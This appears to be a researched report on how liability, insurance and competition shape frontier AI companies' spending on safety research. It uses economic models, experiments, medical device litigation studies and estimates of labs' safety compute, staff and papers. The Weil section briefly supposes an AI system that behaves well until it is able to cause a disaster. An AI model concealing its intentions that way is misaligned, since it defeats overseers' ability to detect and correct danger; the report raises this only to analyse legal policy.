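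Executives' interests may also differ from their company's. If their pay depends on this year's growth, they have less reason to worry about suits that will reach trial after they leave. But Ramakrishnan points out that directors and officers could lose wealth, status and power if the company became insolvent. He adds that under a negligence rule, a company's chief lawyer can tell its leaders that good safety practice will help protect them from bankruptcy, an argument that strict liability would weaken.

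Finally, a liable company may pass the cost on. Tsoy also uses the model of providers and chatbot operators, in which competition can raise safety spending, to study provider liability. Liability gives the provider a direct reason to invest in safety, but the added costs make the business less profitable, which reduces the return on a safer model. Either effect can be larger. In one case, the provider recovers the whole cost through higher fees, so neither safety investment nor anyone's profit changes.

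### The incentive not to know

The discussion so far has assumed that the company knows about the danger and decides what to do about it, but the purpose of safety research is to find dangers. Ramakrishnan explains that the findings can help victims prove what caused their injuries, and can expose a company that knew of the danger to punitive damages. This gives a company a reason not to run tests, and not to investigate further or tell anyone if it finds something worrying. Bad publicity creates some of this pressure even without lawsuits. The problem has already come up in litigation over Meta's internal research.

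The counter-argument is that ignorance is a poor defence. A company that skips a reasonable test may be negligent for that reason alone, while one that tests thoroughly can use its records to show that it took care. Testing also lets a company find and fix flaws before anyone gets hurt.

A hypothetical example shows when each effect is stronger. A company's model has a flaw that will cause $100 million of harm if the model is launched without a repair. If the company launches without studying the flaw, victims have a 20% chance of proving their case, so it expects to pay $20 million. If it studies the flaw and launches anyway, that chance rises to 80% and punitive damages double the award, so it expects to pay $160 million. A company that has studied the flaw will therefore repair it. The table leaves out the cost of the study.

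| Situation | Expected cost of not testing | Cost of testing and repairing |
|---|---|---|
| Repair costs $10 million | $20 million | $10 million |
| Repair costs $60 million | $20 million | $60 million |
| Repair costs $60 million, and skipping the test raises victims' chance of winning to 80% | $80 million | $60 million |

Society would want the company to test and repair in every row, because even the expensive repair costs less than the harm. The company prefers not to test only in the middle row, where the repair is expensive and victims would struggle to win in court without the company's research. In the last row, the prospect of being found negligent leads the company to test.

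Negligence depends on whether a company took well-established precautions, so a company that skips a check all its competitors perform risks being found negligent. It runs much less risk if it doesn't develop a new check. The incentive to avoid learning about risks is therefore strongest for the most exploratory safety research.

Makers of cars and chemicals face a similar temptation, but regulators can require them to test their products and report problems. Ramakrishnan argues that the temptation is stronger for AI developers, which lack a comparable regulator, and more harmful because society depends on them to discover what their models can do.

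Replacing negligence with strict liability would not solve this. Victims would no longer need to prove carelessness, but evidence that the product caused the harm would become even more damaging to the company. Proof of carelessness would still matter for punitive damages.

### Safeguards may gain at the expense of research

Lawsuits may also change which safety work a company funds. Suppose a company with $100 billion to lose is considering two projects that each cost $20 million. The first, a set of age checks and crisis alerts, would cut expected claims over harm to young users from $200 million to $100 million. The second, a research project, would cut the chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe by 0.01 percentage points.

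The safeguards and the research would each prevent $100 million of expected harm. The safeguards would save the company the full amount, but the research would save it only $10 million, because the company could pay no more than a tenth of the catastrophe's cost. The company would therefore fund the safeguards and reject the research.

The gap is wider still because companies have seen what lawsuits look like when families sue over chatbots and suicide, but have no cases to learn from for catastrophes that have not happened. Ramakrishnan notes that legislators have mostly concentrated on the harms in those lawsuits too. Research results also spread to rivals, as *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* points out, so the company that pays for the research gets only part of its value.

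This prediction is about the mix of spending, not the total. A company that hires more safety staff because of lawsuits may also do more research, especially if the same people work on both safeguards and research. Research falls only if safeguards take up staff or computing power that the company would otherwise have used for research.

### Punitive damages for near misses

No court could collect full payment after a catastrophe, so Weil's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* proposes making companies pay for the risk beforehand. Courts would award punitive damages when a model causes a smaller harm that could easily have been far worse. The award would reflect the catastrophe the company risked as well as the injury that occurred.

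Suppose a company releases a model with a flaw that has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a $1 trillion catastrophe, an expected harm of $100 million, and a 1 in 10 chance of causing a minor accident. To make the company bear the whole risk of catastrophe in advance, a court would have to add $1 billion to the compensation for the minor accident. The company would then have a reason to pay for research on the flaw, even though it could never pay for the catastrophe itself.

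If the minor accident had only a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening, the additional award would have to be $100 billion, which might again exceed what the company could pay. Weil acknowledges this weakness in a post for the Institute for Law & AI, where he writes that liability has trouble with uninsurable risks that are unlikely to produce warning shots. An AI system that behaved well until it was able to cause a disaster would pose such a risk.

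A company might also learn to prevent the small accidents that trigger damages while leaving the larger danger in place. To limit this, courts would need to tie damages to accidents that share a cause with the feared catastrophe. They would also have to estimate the chance of an event that has never happened, and experts' estimates vary widely.

Weil's proposal would need changes to the law, because current US law requires provable negligence and greatly limits punitive damages, according to his summary, *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*. The proposal also would not end the race between companies. Weil does not think courts could hold a company near the frontier responsible for harm caused by rivals it provoked into hurrying.

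### Compulsory insurance

Compulsory insurance would replace a small chance of bankruptcy with a regular premium. *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) describes a person with $100,000 in assets who has a 1% chance of causing $1 million of harm. Without insurance, the person's expected payment is $1,000. With $500,000 of cover, the premium is $5,000. If the insurer can observe how careful the person is, reducing the risk from 1% to 0.9% lowers the premium by $500, whereas an uninsured person would save only $100 in expected payments.

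For the company in the first example, a fair premium for full insurance against the $100 billion harm would be $1 billion. The $10 million measure would lower the premium to $500 million, so the company would save money by adopting it. Even the lower premium would take half of the company's assets, though Shavell notes that firms may be able to borrow against future profits to pay for insurance. A company whose expected profits could not cover the harm it was likely to cause should arguably not be in that business.

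Compulsory insurance fails as a remedy if insurers cannot judge how careful a company is. Shavell's utility might have $200 million in assets and a compulsory $1 billion policy. If more frequent inspections would not lower its premium, the utility has less reason to pay for them than if its own money were at risk. An insurer of AI companies would have to distinguish research that reduces danger from research that only looks good on an insurance application.

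Insurance can also discourage a company from investigating its own risks. *Liability, Insurance and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk* (Bajtelsmit and Thistle, 2014) found that when insurance is available, information about risk can have negative value to the company that obtains it. A company that learns it is unusually dangerous may have to pay more for cover.

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* proposes a narrower mandate, under which a specialised insurer, ideally owned jointly by the AI developers, would cover a few major companies for catastrophes that ordinary policies exclude. A developer could not meet the requirement with an insurer it alone owned. The insurer could fund safety research that benefits all its members, much as car insurers jointly paid for a research institute that develops safety technology and rates how well vehicles protect people in crashes.

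Cristian Trout, who wrote the proposal, works for a company that insures AI, although it did not fund the article. He acknowledges that insurers in other fields have set prices too low to win customers and have encouraged policyholders to comply superficially or hide information. A single insurer would have less reason to undercut rivals, but it would still have to set prices for a risk with almost no history of claims. Weil also supports insurance requirements and would increase them as a model's potentially dangerous capabilities grow, according to a Berkman Klein Center description of his framework.

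### Protecting companies that test and disclose

Legal protection could directly address companies' incentive not to learn about risks, for example by preventing victims from using a company's own safety study as evidence against it. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Dean Ball gives a broader reason to limit lawsuits over frontier development. He expects that without such limits, judges and juries with no particular expertise would write the first important safety standards, in a field where "every month matters". He still thinks tort law has a useful role, especially in cases about how people deploy and use AI.

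Protecting companies from having their safety tests used in court could discourage repairs if testing is the only condition. In the earlier example, a company that studied the flaw and launched anyway faced an expected cost of $160 million. If the court could not see the study, that cost would fall back to $20 million. The company would no longer have a financial reason to avoid the research, but it would also have none to make the $60 million repair. Victims would also lose evidence. Protection would work better if a company received it only after telling an independent body what it had found and acting on the result.

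Ramakrishnan would instead make ignorance more expensive, and suggests that legislatures consider extra damages for developers that fail to investigate and disclose harms or do not employ independent evaluators. After a catastrophe, directors and officers who had not brought in such evaluators could be personally liable. In the same example, victims of an untested flaw have a 20% chance of winning, so testing and repairing would be the cheaper choice only if the total award exceeded $300 million, three times the harm.

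Ramakrishnan doubts that any change to liability can fully overcome the incentives it creates. In 2024 he argued that AI regulation should build on tort law because dangerous capabilities had not yet emerged. He now says they are emerging, and wants the law to require developers to investigate risks in advance, with independent parties empowered to check their work. Weil still wants liability at the centre, and in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024) rejects the view that lawsuits should mostly fill gaps until regulation arrives.

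## Experiments on racing and studies of liability in other industries

Experiments with volunteers, and studies of industries with a long history of lawsuits, offer a partial test of the economic models.

### A race between strangers

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired strangers recruited online, each playing a company in a technological race. In every round, both players chose at the same time between Safe development, which moved them forward one step, and Unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps. The race lasted at least five rounds, and each extra round had a 20% chance of being the last.

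Players earned 1 point each in a round if both chose Safe and 2 points each if both chose Unsafe. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 points and the Safe player 0.6. These amounts were small compared with the prize of 100 points for the player who was ahead at the end, which tied players split. However, a player who had chosen Unsafe might suffer a setback after winning or tying, and would then lose everything earned in the race:

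chance of setback = maximum risk × share of rounds in which the player chose Unsafe

The maximum risk was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. A setback never harmed the rival or anyone else.

The table shows how many points a player could expect from a race of average length (nine rounds) if both players made the same choice in every round.

| Player's choice and rival's choice | 10% maximum risk | 60% maximum risk | 90% maximum risk |
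|---|---|---|---|
| Safe against Safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Unsafe against Unsafe | 61 | 27 | 7 |
| Unsafe against Safe | 109 | 49 | 12 |
| Safe against Unsafe | 5 | 5 | 5 |

At the lowest risk level, two players who both choose Unsafe do slightly better than two who both choose Safe, so they would gain nothing by agreeing to play Safe. At the highest risk level, always choosing Unsafe works very badly, but choosing it in a single round is enough to beat a rival who always chooses Safe. That one choice carries a 10% chance of a setback and raises the player's expected earnings from 59 points to about 99.

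Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions before collecting data. They expected people to choose Unsafe less often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and they expected people's appetite for risk, measured by a choice between gambles, to predict how often they chose Unsafe. The main analysis, which covered 338 people, supported neither prediction. People in the 60% and 90% groups both chose Unsafe about 56% of the time, and the gambles people preferred did not predict their choices in the race.

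Fernández Domingos and Han then added the 10% group, which chose Unsafe 64% of the time. The difference from the other groups was statistically significant in a simple comparison, but not after the researchers adjusted for age, sex, nationality and attitude to risk. The groups also differed in more than their maximum risk. They took part on different dates, and South Africans made up 69% of the 10% group but 23% of the 60% group.

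The finding in the paper's title comes from an analysis that the researchers had not planned in advance. The odds that a player would choose Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high after a rival's Unsafe choice as after a Safe one. That would raise a 50% chance of choosing Unsafe to about 70%. The link was weaker and just short of statistically significant in the type of analysis they had preregistered, which allows for some pairs being less safe than others throughout.

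The evidence that falling behind makes people less careful is weaker still. When both players had chosen Safe in the previous round, each step of a player's lead lowered the odds of an Unsafe choice by about a quarter. This result was barely significant, and only when the analysis controlled for the player's first choice in the race. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, those who were ahead were, if anything, more likely to choose it again. The experiment therefore gives more support to the idea that people copy an unsafe rival than to the idea that they take risks to catch up. Fernández Domingos and Han caution that even the copying is an association, because each choice reflects the whole history of the race until then.

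If executives also match their rivals, one company's shortcuts would spread, and so might its restraint, as in the model by Bueno de Mesquita and his colleagues. But the players in the experiment saw each other's choices after every round, whereas AI companies may learn about a rival's internal work only months later. The players also had no board, customers or safety staff, and their bonus was at most £5.

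The design limits the conclusions in other ways. Every player had a rival, so without a comparison group working alone, the experiment cannot show whether competition itself made players less safe. It also cannot show whether safety work slows real companies down, because the rules made Unsafe development faster and more profitable. It left out harm to outsiders, which is the main reason to expect companies to spend too little on safety. Players always knew the size of the risk and could not pay to investigate it, so they chose whether to accept a known danger, not whether to fund research.

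### Choosing not to know

Other experiments have studied whether people want to know if their choices harm others. In *Exploiting Moral Wiggle Room*, Dana, Weber and Kuang (2007) asked people to choose between $6 and $5 for themselves. When participants could see that taking $6 would leave another person with $1, while taking $5 would give that person $5 too, most took $5.

In another version, the computer hid what the other person would get. Taking $6 might hurt that person, or it might be better for both of them. Participants could find out for free by clicking a button, but 44% chose without looking (Grossman and Hua, 2025, *Willful Ignorance in Social Decisions*). Some people who would have been generous if they had known the facts apparently used their ignorance as an excuse to take the extra dollar.

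The result has held up well. *Exploiting moral wiggle room* (Larson and Capra, 2009) confirmed it with a double-blind design, which stops the experimenters from linking choices to particular people. Grossman and Hua combined 14 studies and found that 1,492 of 3,332 participants (45%) avoided the information, with rates ranging from 16% to 73% between studies. *Ignorance by Choice* (Vu and colleagues, 2023), a larger meta-analysis covering 6,531 people, found an average of 40%. It also found that altruistic choices were 15.6 percentage points less common when people could avoid the information than when they received it automatically.

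Grossman and Hua note that inattention, rather than a wish for an excuse, may explain a sizable share of the failures to click, and that studies of Norwegians and of charitable donations have found no effect. Small changes to the design also matter a great deal. In one experiment, ignorance fell sharply when people had to choose whether to look, and fell further when the information appeared unless they declined it. Time pressure made ignorance more common.

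Nobody in these experiments could be sued, so keeping safety tests out of court might not fully remove executives' temptation to avoid unwelcome findings. The effect of defaults suggests that companies would learn more if testing were required unless they had a reason to skip it. But the participants were individuals making a quick choice about a few dollars. Safety research can take years and cost millions, and AI companies employ people who took their jobs because they wanted to find the dangers.

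Dana and his colleagues also tested what happens when people share responsibility. According to Marginal Revolution's *Moral Wiggle Room* (2006), the selfish outcome occurred only if two people both voted for it. People were much more likely to choose selfishly in these pairs than when deciding alone. Members of a board or launch committee may behave the same way, although a chief executive who overrules a safety team is easier to single out for blame.

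### What happened when liability rose or fell

In 1993, the economists Kip Viscusi and Michael Moore published evidence that product liability in the United States usually encouraged innovation. The business scholar Michael Porter had argued three years earlier that it was so extreme and uncertain that it slowed innovation. Viscusi and Moore compared large companies across US industries from 1984 to 1987, using what each paid for product liability insurance as a measure of its legal risk. Liability costs raised research and development intensity by 15% at their average level, but lowered it when they were very high.

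This supports the idea that moderate liability encourages research and heavy liability suppresses it. However, a company with inventive but risky products might pay more for insurance and also spend more on research, without either causing the other. Viscusi and Moore also counted all research and development, so their figure does not show how much of the increase went to safety. In a later article for the Cato Institute, *Does product liability make us safer*, Viscusi argued that unpredictable damage awards harm new products with uncertain risks the most, and can block inventions that would have reduced accidents.

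The economists Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo have since studied cases in which the law or a wave of lawsuits changed the risk for some inventors but not others, which makes it easier to separate cause from coincidence. *Tort Reform and Innovation* (Galasso and Luo, 2016) examines state laws that cap what patients can win for pain and suffering when they sue over medical treatment. Between 1985 and 2005, 25 states introduced or removed such caps. When a cap was in force, inventors in that state filed about 14% fewer medical device patents. Patents for non-medical measuring instruments did not fall similarly.

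Doctors who fear lawsuits have a reason to buy devices that make treatment safer, so limiting their liability weakens demand for them. Consistent with this, the decline in patents was largest in fields where patients sue often, such as surgery and orthopaedics, and negligible in dentistry. The study counted all medical device patents, so it is only indirect evidence about safety research.

### When suppliers walked away

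Lawsuits had the opposite effect on medical implants. In 1990, Vitek went bankrupt after its jaw implants began to fail. Patients then sued DuPont, a much richer company that had supplied one of the materials. DuPont won every case that went to trial, but this took ten years and cost more than $40 million (Galasso and Luo, 2019, *When does product liability risk chill innovation?*). Each implant contained five cents' worth of DuPont's material, which had earned the company only a few thousand dollars in total.

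DuPont stopped selling materials for permanent implants, and other suppliers followed. In an industry survey, about 60% of suppliers said they were unwilling to serve implant makers, mainly because they feared being sued. After 1990, implant patenting fell 36% relative to patenting of other medical devices. Galasso and Luo left jaw and breast implants out of this calculation because both were at the centre of the lawsuits and their failures might have discouraged inventors for other reasons.

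Patenting by US implant makers also fell compared with that of foreign makers, who could more easily buy materials elsewhere. This suggests that the loss of suppliers mattered more than a general fear of implants. The suppliers' own research on polymers did not decline, since implants were a tiny part of their business. In 1998, Congress exempted suppliers from liability if they had no part in designing or making the implant, and implant patenting gradually recovered four to five years later.

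The implant study also measured all innovation, so the lost inventions may have included safer implants as well as riskier ones. Galasso and Luo estimate that losing the devices cost society at least $4.1 billion a year, but their figure does not subtract the harm some of those devices might have done.

### When manufacturers faced the lawsuits

The most direct evidence about safety research comes from companies that patients sued over their own products. *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* (Galasso and Luo, 2024) tracks 45 leading medical device companies from 1995 to 2020. While a company was fighting a large group of lawsuits over one type of device, it was about 40% less likely in any given year to apply for approval of a new device of that type. The litigation lasted seven years on average. Other companies that made the same type of device also introduced fewer new products,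 though the drop was half as large.

Safety research seems to have increased over the same period. Galasso and Luo searched patent titles and abstracts for words such as "safe", "reliable", "error" and "failure". During litigation, companies were more likely to file patents containing these words, and these patents made up a larger share of all their patents. Both measures returned to their earlier levels when the litigation ended. Deaths and injuries also made up a smaller share of the problems reported with devices introduced during and after the lawsuits, although Galasso and Luo lacked data on how many patients used the devices.

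Patents capture only some safety research. A company can patent a safer valve, but not the discovery that its existing valve is dangerous. The increase in safety patents therefore shows that companies looked for solutions to a problem that was already the subject of lawsuits, but not that they became more willing to look for unknown dangers.

The companies also seem to have held back some improvements. A redesign can help patients argue in court that the original product was defective, and lawyers advise companies to consider this before changing a product during litigation. Galasso and Luo think this may be one reason the number of new products recovered only after the cases ended, however long the cases lasted.

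Their study is also a rare test of whether openness attracts lawsuits. The US Food and Drug Administration normally publishes reports of injuries and faults involving medical devices, but from 1999 to 2019 it kept 5.8 million reports in a separate database hidden from the public. Companies were more likely to be sued over a device when it had more public reports, but additional hidden reports made no difference. This gives a company a reason to keep bad news private, even if it has already done the research. Once a lawsuit starts, however, discovery can still expose the company's own documents.

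### How far the findings apply to AI

| Change in liability | Effect | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|---|
| Higher insurance costs for large companies | 15% higher research intensity at the average cost | All research and development |
| Caps on damages against doctors | 14% fewer medical device patents | All medical device inventions |
| Lawsuits against suppliers of implant materials | 36% fewer implant patents | All implant inventions except jaw and breast implants |
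| Lawsuits against device makers | 40% lower chance of a new product, but more safety patents | New products, with safety patents counted separately |

These differences depend partly on the size of the legal risk and partly on whether those who could be sued can make the product safer. Doctors could buy better devices, and manufacturers could redesign them. DuPont did not design the implants and earned almost nothing from them, so leaving the market was its easiest way to reduce the risk.

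Frontier AI companies are partly in DuPont's position because they sell a general-purpose product to many smaller businesses, some of which could not pay for the harm they might cause. Brookings' *Risk perception tort liability and emerging technologies* points to the same structure in other new technologies, and Galasso and Luo name AI as a field where suppliers might withdraw. But AI is the main business of companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, and they are closer to the device makers in their ability to fix the product, since they can change how their models behave. They are more likely to stop serving a few risky uses, such as medical advice, than to leave the market.

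Some business customers of AI companies are in a similar position to the doctors. Making those customers liable for a chatbot's mistakes could therefore lead AI companies to spend more on safety, if the customers can tell which models are safer.

The comparison with medical devices is weakest for the most serious dangers. An injured patient can usually identify the device and its maker, a regulator reviews the riskiest devices before sale, and manufacturers must report injuries. People harmed by AI often lack these protections. Device makers also increased their safety research while they were in court and reduced it when the cases ended. If AI companies respond the same way, lawsuits over harm to chatbot users would lead to more research on that harm, but not on dangers that have not yet hurt anyone.

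## How much companies put into safety research

Galasso and Luo could trace device makers' safety research through patents. There is less of a record of AI companies' safety research, and no frontier AI company appears to publish a full safety budget.

Securities filings are the most likely place to find a figure for a company's safety spending. When the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai listed their shares in Hong Kong in January 2026, they disclosed spending $141 million and $216 million, respectively, in a year on computing power ("compute") for research and development. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, used these figures to estimate how much went to the training runs behind released models. The disclosed totals do not separate safety research from capability research.

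Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public in October. The cover of its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states that the company must balance its shareholders' financial interests against its public purpose, the responsible development of AI. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), a close reading of the filing by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, lists ten main takeaways, which include roughly $800 billion in compute commitments but no safety budget.

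Without a budget, outsiders have to rely on compute, staff numbers and published papers, and each of these gives a different answer.

### One week of computing at Anthropic

On 17 September 2026, Anthropic published an estimate that safety work used about 6% of its compute for AI research and development between 13 and 20 July, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*. This estimate is the closest thing to a budget figure.

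A six percent share for safety research can still be a lot of money. Josh You of the research group Epoch AI estimates in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute and infrastructure between July and September 2026. If half of that went to research and development, and six percent of that half to safety research, then safety research used about $300 million of compute in the quarter. The assumption of half is based on OpenAI's split in 2025. If research and development received a quarter or three quarters instead, the figure would be $150 million or $450 million. These figures don't include salaries.

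In a model of the AI race, Gan gave safety research 5% of all compute and capability research 50%, so safety got about 9% of research compute. Anthropic, which says it takes safety more seriously than its rivals, reported a lower share, about 6%.

A single week may not be typical, since a large training run could lower the safety share and testing before a launch could raise it. The figure also depends on what Anthropic counts as safety work. *Anthropic, 내부의 AI 개발 속도를 측정하는 3가지 지표 공개 공개* (박정환, 2026), a Korean summary of the method, explains that outsiders would need the company's definitions to check the figure and would have to rerun its classification on a random sample of the computing jobs. Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators work inside the company and monitor such figures. It considers compute one of the easiest parts of AI development to verify, according to *Anthropic details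 practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026).

Two proposals from November 2026 show how hard it would be to separate safety research from capability research if a company had a reason to cheat. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, want each company to log the chip hours and purpose of every computing job and publish the totals. They argue that this basic version is too easy to manipulate, but that stronger audits could limit the error to about 6%. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, would count doubtful work as capability research, because companies might relabel projects to escape a limit. A company that wanted to look responsible would also have a motive to relabel work as safety research.

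In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic says it would expect its numbers to shift if AI developers coordinated on slowing down. This fits the view that competition affects how Anthropic divides its compute, although Anthropic is referring to several measurements and doesn't say how much they would change.

### OpenAI's promise of 20%

In July 2023, OpenAI announced a new team, Superalignment, to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. It said it would dedicate 20% of the compute it had secured by then to the work over four years. This is the clearest numerical promise about safety research that any frontier company has made, though it was still open to interpretation.

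Fortune reported in May 2024 that the team never received anything close to that amount. Half a dozen people familiar with its work said that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for more compute. One said that the company had never settled how to calculate the 20%. Jan Leike, who had led the team with Ilya Sutskever, resigned that month and wrote that it had sometimes struggled for compute. OpenAI then disbanded the team.

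OpenAI replied that summer, in a letter to US senators, that the commitment had always covered safety work across the company. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, publicly described the commitment as at least 20% of computing resources for safety efforts throughout the company. The original announcement partly supports this reading, because in it OpenAI called the new team its main bet and said many other teams would contribute. But OpenAI also introduced the team and the 20% in the same sentence, so readers naturally connected them.

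The two descriptions also imply different amounts of compute. "Secured to date" fixes the amount in 2023, while a share of computing resources grows with the company. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) can be used to estimate the difference, since it measures each company's compute as the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would provide the same computing power.

| OpenAI's compute, in H100 equivalents | End of 2023 | End of 2024 | End of 2025 |
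|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 103,000 | 386,000 | 1,743,000 |
| 20% of the 2023 total | 20,600 | 20,600 | 20,600 |
| The same amount as a share of the current total | 20% | 5.3% | 1.2% |
| 20% of the current total | 20,600 | 77,200 | 348,600 |

By the end of 2025, the version of the promise that grew with OpenAI's compute was about 17 times as large as the fixed version. The fixed version may be somewhat larger than the table shows, because the compute OpenAI had "secured" by July 2023 could include chips it had ordered but not yet received. Epoch AI's estimates are also uncertain, ranging from 1.25 million to 2.19 million for the last total.

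OpenAI could easily have kept the small version of its promise while using very little of its compute for safety research. The large version, 20% of all its compute, would be a major commitment. About half of OpenAI's compute in 2025 went to research and development, so safety would take up 40% of that half if none of the safety work took place while serving customers. If OpenAI counts the filters and monitors that run alongside ChatGPT as safety work, it could reach 20% with much less research.

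Outsiders cannot check either version without knowing how the company divides its compute. AI companies rarely disclose this, as Denain and Wu note, so Fortune's account is the best evidence on the promise to the Superalignment team. The account relies on anonymous sources, but it agrees with Leike's public complaint, and OpenAI, in its reply, disputed who the promise was for more than how much compute the team had received.

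### Counting safety staff

In March 2026, the columnist Parmy Olson published what she called a rough estimate of AI companies' safety staffing in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*. According to Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, a short online summary, she counted about 373 people working full time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4% of their more than 11,000 employees.

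Mentat describes Olson's method of classifying staff as undisclosed and notes that research on AI behaviour, attempts to break a model's protections, content moderation and policy are different jobs. If she included moderators, her count mixes research with product safeguards, and leaving them out would bring it closer to the number of safety researchers.

The 11,000 employees include salespeople, lawyers and recruiters, so 3.4% is the safety share of all staff, not of researchers. If 3,000 were researchers, including all 373 safety staff, the safety share of researchers would be about 12%. Counting part-time safety work could raise the share further, because the full-time figure leaves out an engineer who spends one day a week testing a model for dangerous behaviour.

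Companies also vary widely around the average. xAI's safety team reportedly has two or three people, and OpenAI's has roughly 200. These companies recruit from the same pool of researchers and compete for many of the same customers, so competition alone doesn't explain the gap.

A change in one company's safety staff over time would be more informative than a single total. Goldman (2024) reported in *Exodus at OpenAI* a former researcher's estimate that nearly half of OpenAI's staff working on the safety of artificial general intelligence had left by August 2024. Staff may leave because the company is cutting research, because they have lost confidence in the company, or because rivals have offered them better jobs. Departures alone also don't show how much the total changed, because the company may have hired people or moved them into the work.

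In March 2026, OpenAI was reportedly planning to nearly double its workforce within the year. If it did so without hiring any safety researchers, the safety share of its staff would nearly halve while the amount of safety research stayed the same. That would be a decline if the danger grows with the rest of the company's work, but not otherwise.

### What companies publish

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) covers 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025. The papers came from five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six US universities. The team used a keyword search and then a language model to pick out 1,178 papers on safety and reliability, 383 from companies and 795 from universities.

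Many papers have authors from several institutions, so Strauss and colleagues also credited each institution in proportion to its share of each paper's authors. Counted this way, safety and reliability made up 16% of the companies' papers and 12% of the universities'. Universities do not have to launch a model before a rival does, so if competition strongly reduced the safety share of published research, one might have expected the companies' share to be lower than the universities'.

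The comparison is rough, because university researchers may choose other subjects when they lack access to the largest models, and companies publish only what suits them. The category is also broader than safety research in the narrow sense, since it includes ordinary reliability and some methods that mainly make products more useful.

Google DeepMind published more safety and reliability papers than any of the universities. It published 969 papers on generative AI in general, after adjusting for shared authorship, compared with 369 from Microsoft, 64 each from Meta and OpenAI, and 62 from Anthropic. The Meta figure is probably too low, because Strauss and colleagues did not collect papers from Meta's website. Anthropic and OpenAI published few papers, but other researchers cited each company's safety work more often than that of any university in the study.

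Company research concentrated on alignment, which means getting a model to behave as people intend, and on testing and evaluation. Universities studied bias much more than the companies did. The companies published little on policy, the safety of AI agents, or what happens once people use a product.

Strauss and colleagues then searched all the papers, including those they had not classed as safety research, for words related to harms that occur when AI is in use.

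| Subject | University papers | Company papers |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 53 | 9 |
| Misinformation | 53 | 8 |
| Finance | 36 | 9 |
| Factual and coding errors | 28 | 24 |
| Persuasion, flattery and similar behaviour | 16 | 6 |
| Advertising and hiring | 16 | 5 |
| Audits and disclosure | 15 | 7 |
| Copyright | 3 | 2 |

These subjects appeared in only 4% of company papers and 6% of university papers. No company paper in the sample dealt with addiction to chatbots or relationships with them, and only four papers in the whole database covered moderation and filtering. The keywords will have missed some relevant work. The 4% is a share of all generative AI papers, not of safety research.

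In the liability models, lawsuits draw money towards harms that already have victims, so it is surprising that the companies' papers lean towards how an AI model behaves before release. Strauss and colleagues attribute this partly to commercial incentives, but also to researchers' long-standing concern with catastrophic risks. If the second explanation is right, companies employ people who care about dangers no customer has complained of. In the liability models, companies neglect research on such dangers.

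Companies may also study harm to their users and keep the results private. Strauss and colleagues call secrecy about data from products in use a rational response to lawsuits and competition. Counting published papers would not show whether a company had never studied addiction or had studied it thoroughly and published nothing.

### A count of the companies' own research pages

In January 2026, Finke (2026) gathered 59 research posts from OpenAI's website, 86 from Anthropic's and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's index for *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*. Finke used a Gemini model to estimate from each title the probability that the work was about safety, capabilities or something else, and then estimated how each company's safety share had changed.

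Safety research's share of Anthropic's publications had fallen steadily, while OpenAI's share had risen and Google DeepMind's had risen slightly. Finke suggested that Anthropic owes its reputation for safety mostly to its work around 2023, and that the two companies might rank equally on their recent output. He also suggested that Anthropic's product teams may have started to publish more, which would lower the safety share without any cut in safety research.

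The method has serious weaknesses, several of which Finke acknowledged. A short post counts as much as a year-long study, and OpenAI seems to set a higher bar for posting than Anthropic. The companies' margins of error overlap or nearly overlap. Readers of Finke's post added that he had missed a separate website where Anthropic publishes much of its alignment research, which undermines the most striking result. They also noted that Google DeepMind publishes a lot of science unrelated to its language models, which makes its safety share look smaller.

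The most damaging objection came from a reader who argued that the important question is what fraction of work on the most advanced language models is about safety, and that companies publish little of that work. Finke had assumed that companies would publish successful results after about six months.

### Research that stays inside

Secrecy can make safety's share of a company's published research higher or lower than its share of all the company's research. Suppose a company runs 1,000 research projects, of which 60 are about safety. If it publishes half of its safety projects but only a tenth of the other 940, the public sees 30 safety papers and 94 others, so safety appears to be 24% of its research instead of 6%. If it publishes only three safety projects and the same 94 others, safety appears to be 3%.

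The first case is probably more common, since rivals would most like to copy capability research. This may partly explain why safety makes up 16% of the companies' papers in the study by Strauss and colleagues but only 6% of Anthropic's research compute. Safety experiments may also need less compute than training a new model.

Companies also leave some of their safety research unpublished. *On closed-door AI safety research*, an essay that draws on conversations with current and former staff, attributes most of this to ordinary causes. Writing a good paper takes time, and small engineering improvements may not seem worth writing up. Some results would help attackers get around a model's protections. Others might end up in the training data of later models and teach them the behaviour the researchers were worried about.

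The essay's other explanations are commercial and more speculative. A company that sells reliability to businesses may not want to give its methods to competitors. If it expects stricter regulation, it may keep secret a technique that would help it comply before they do. It may also withhold a protection that it considers too expensive to use, because critics would ask why the company wasn't using it.

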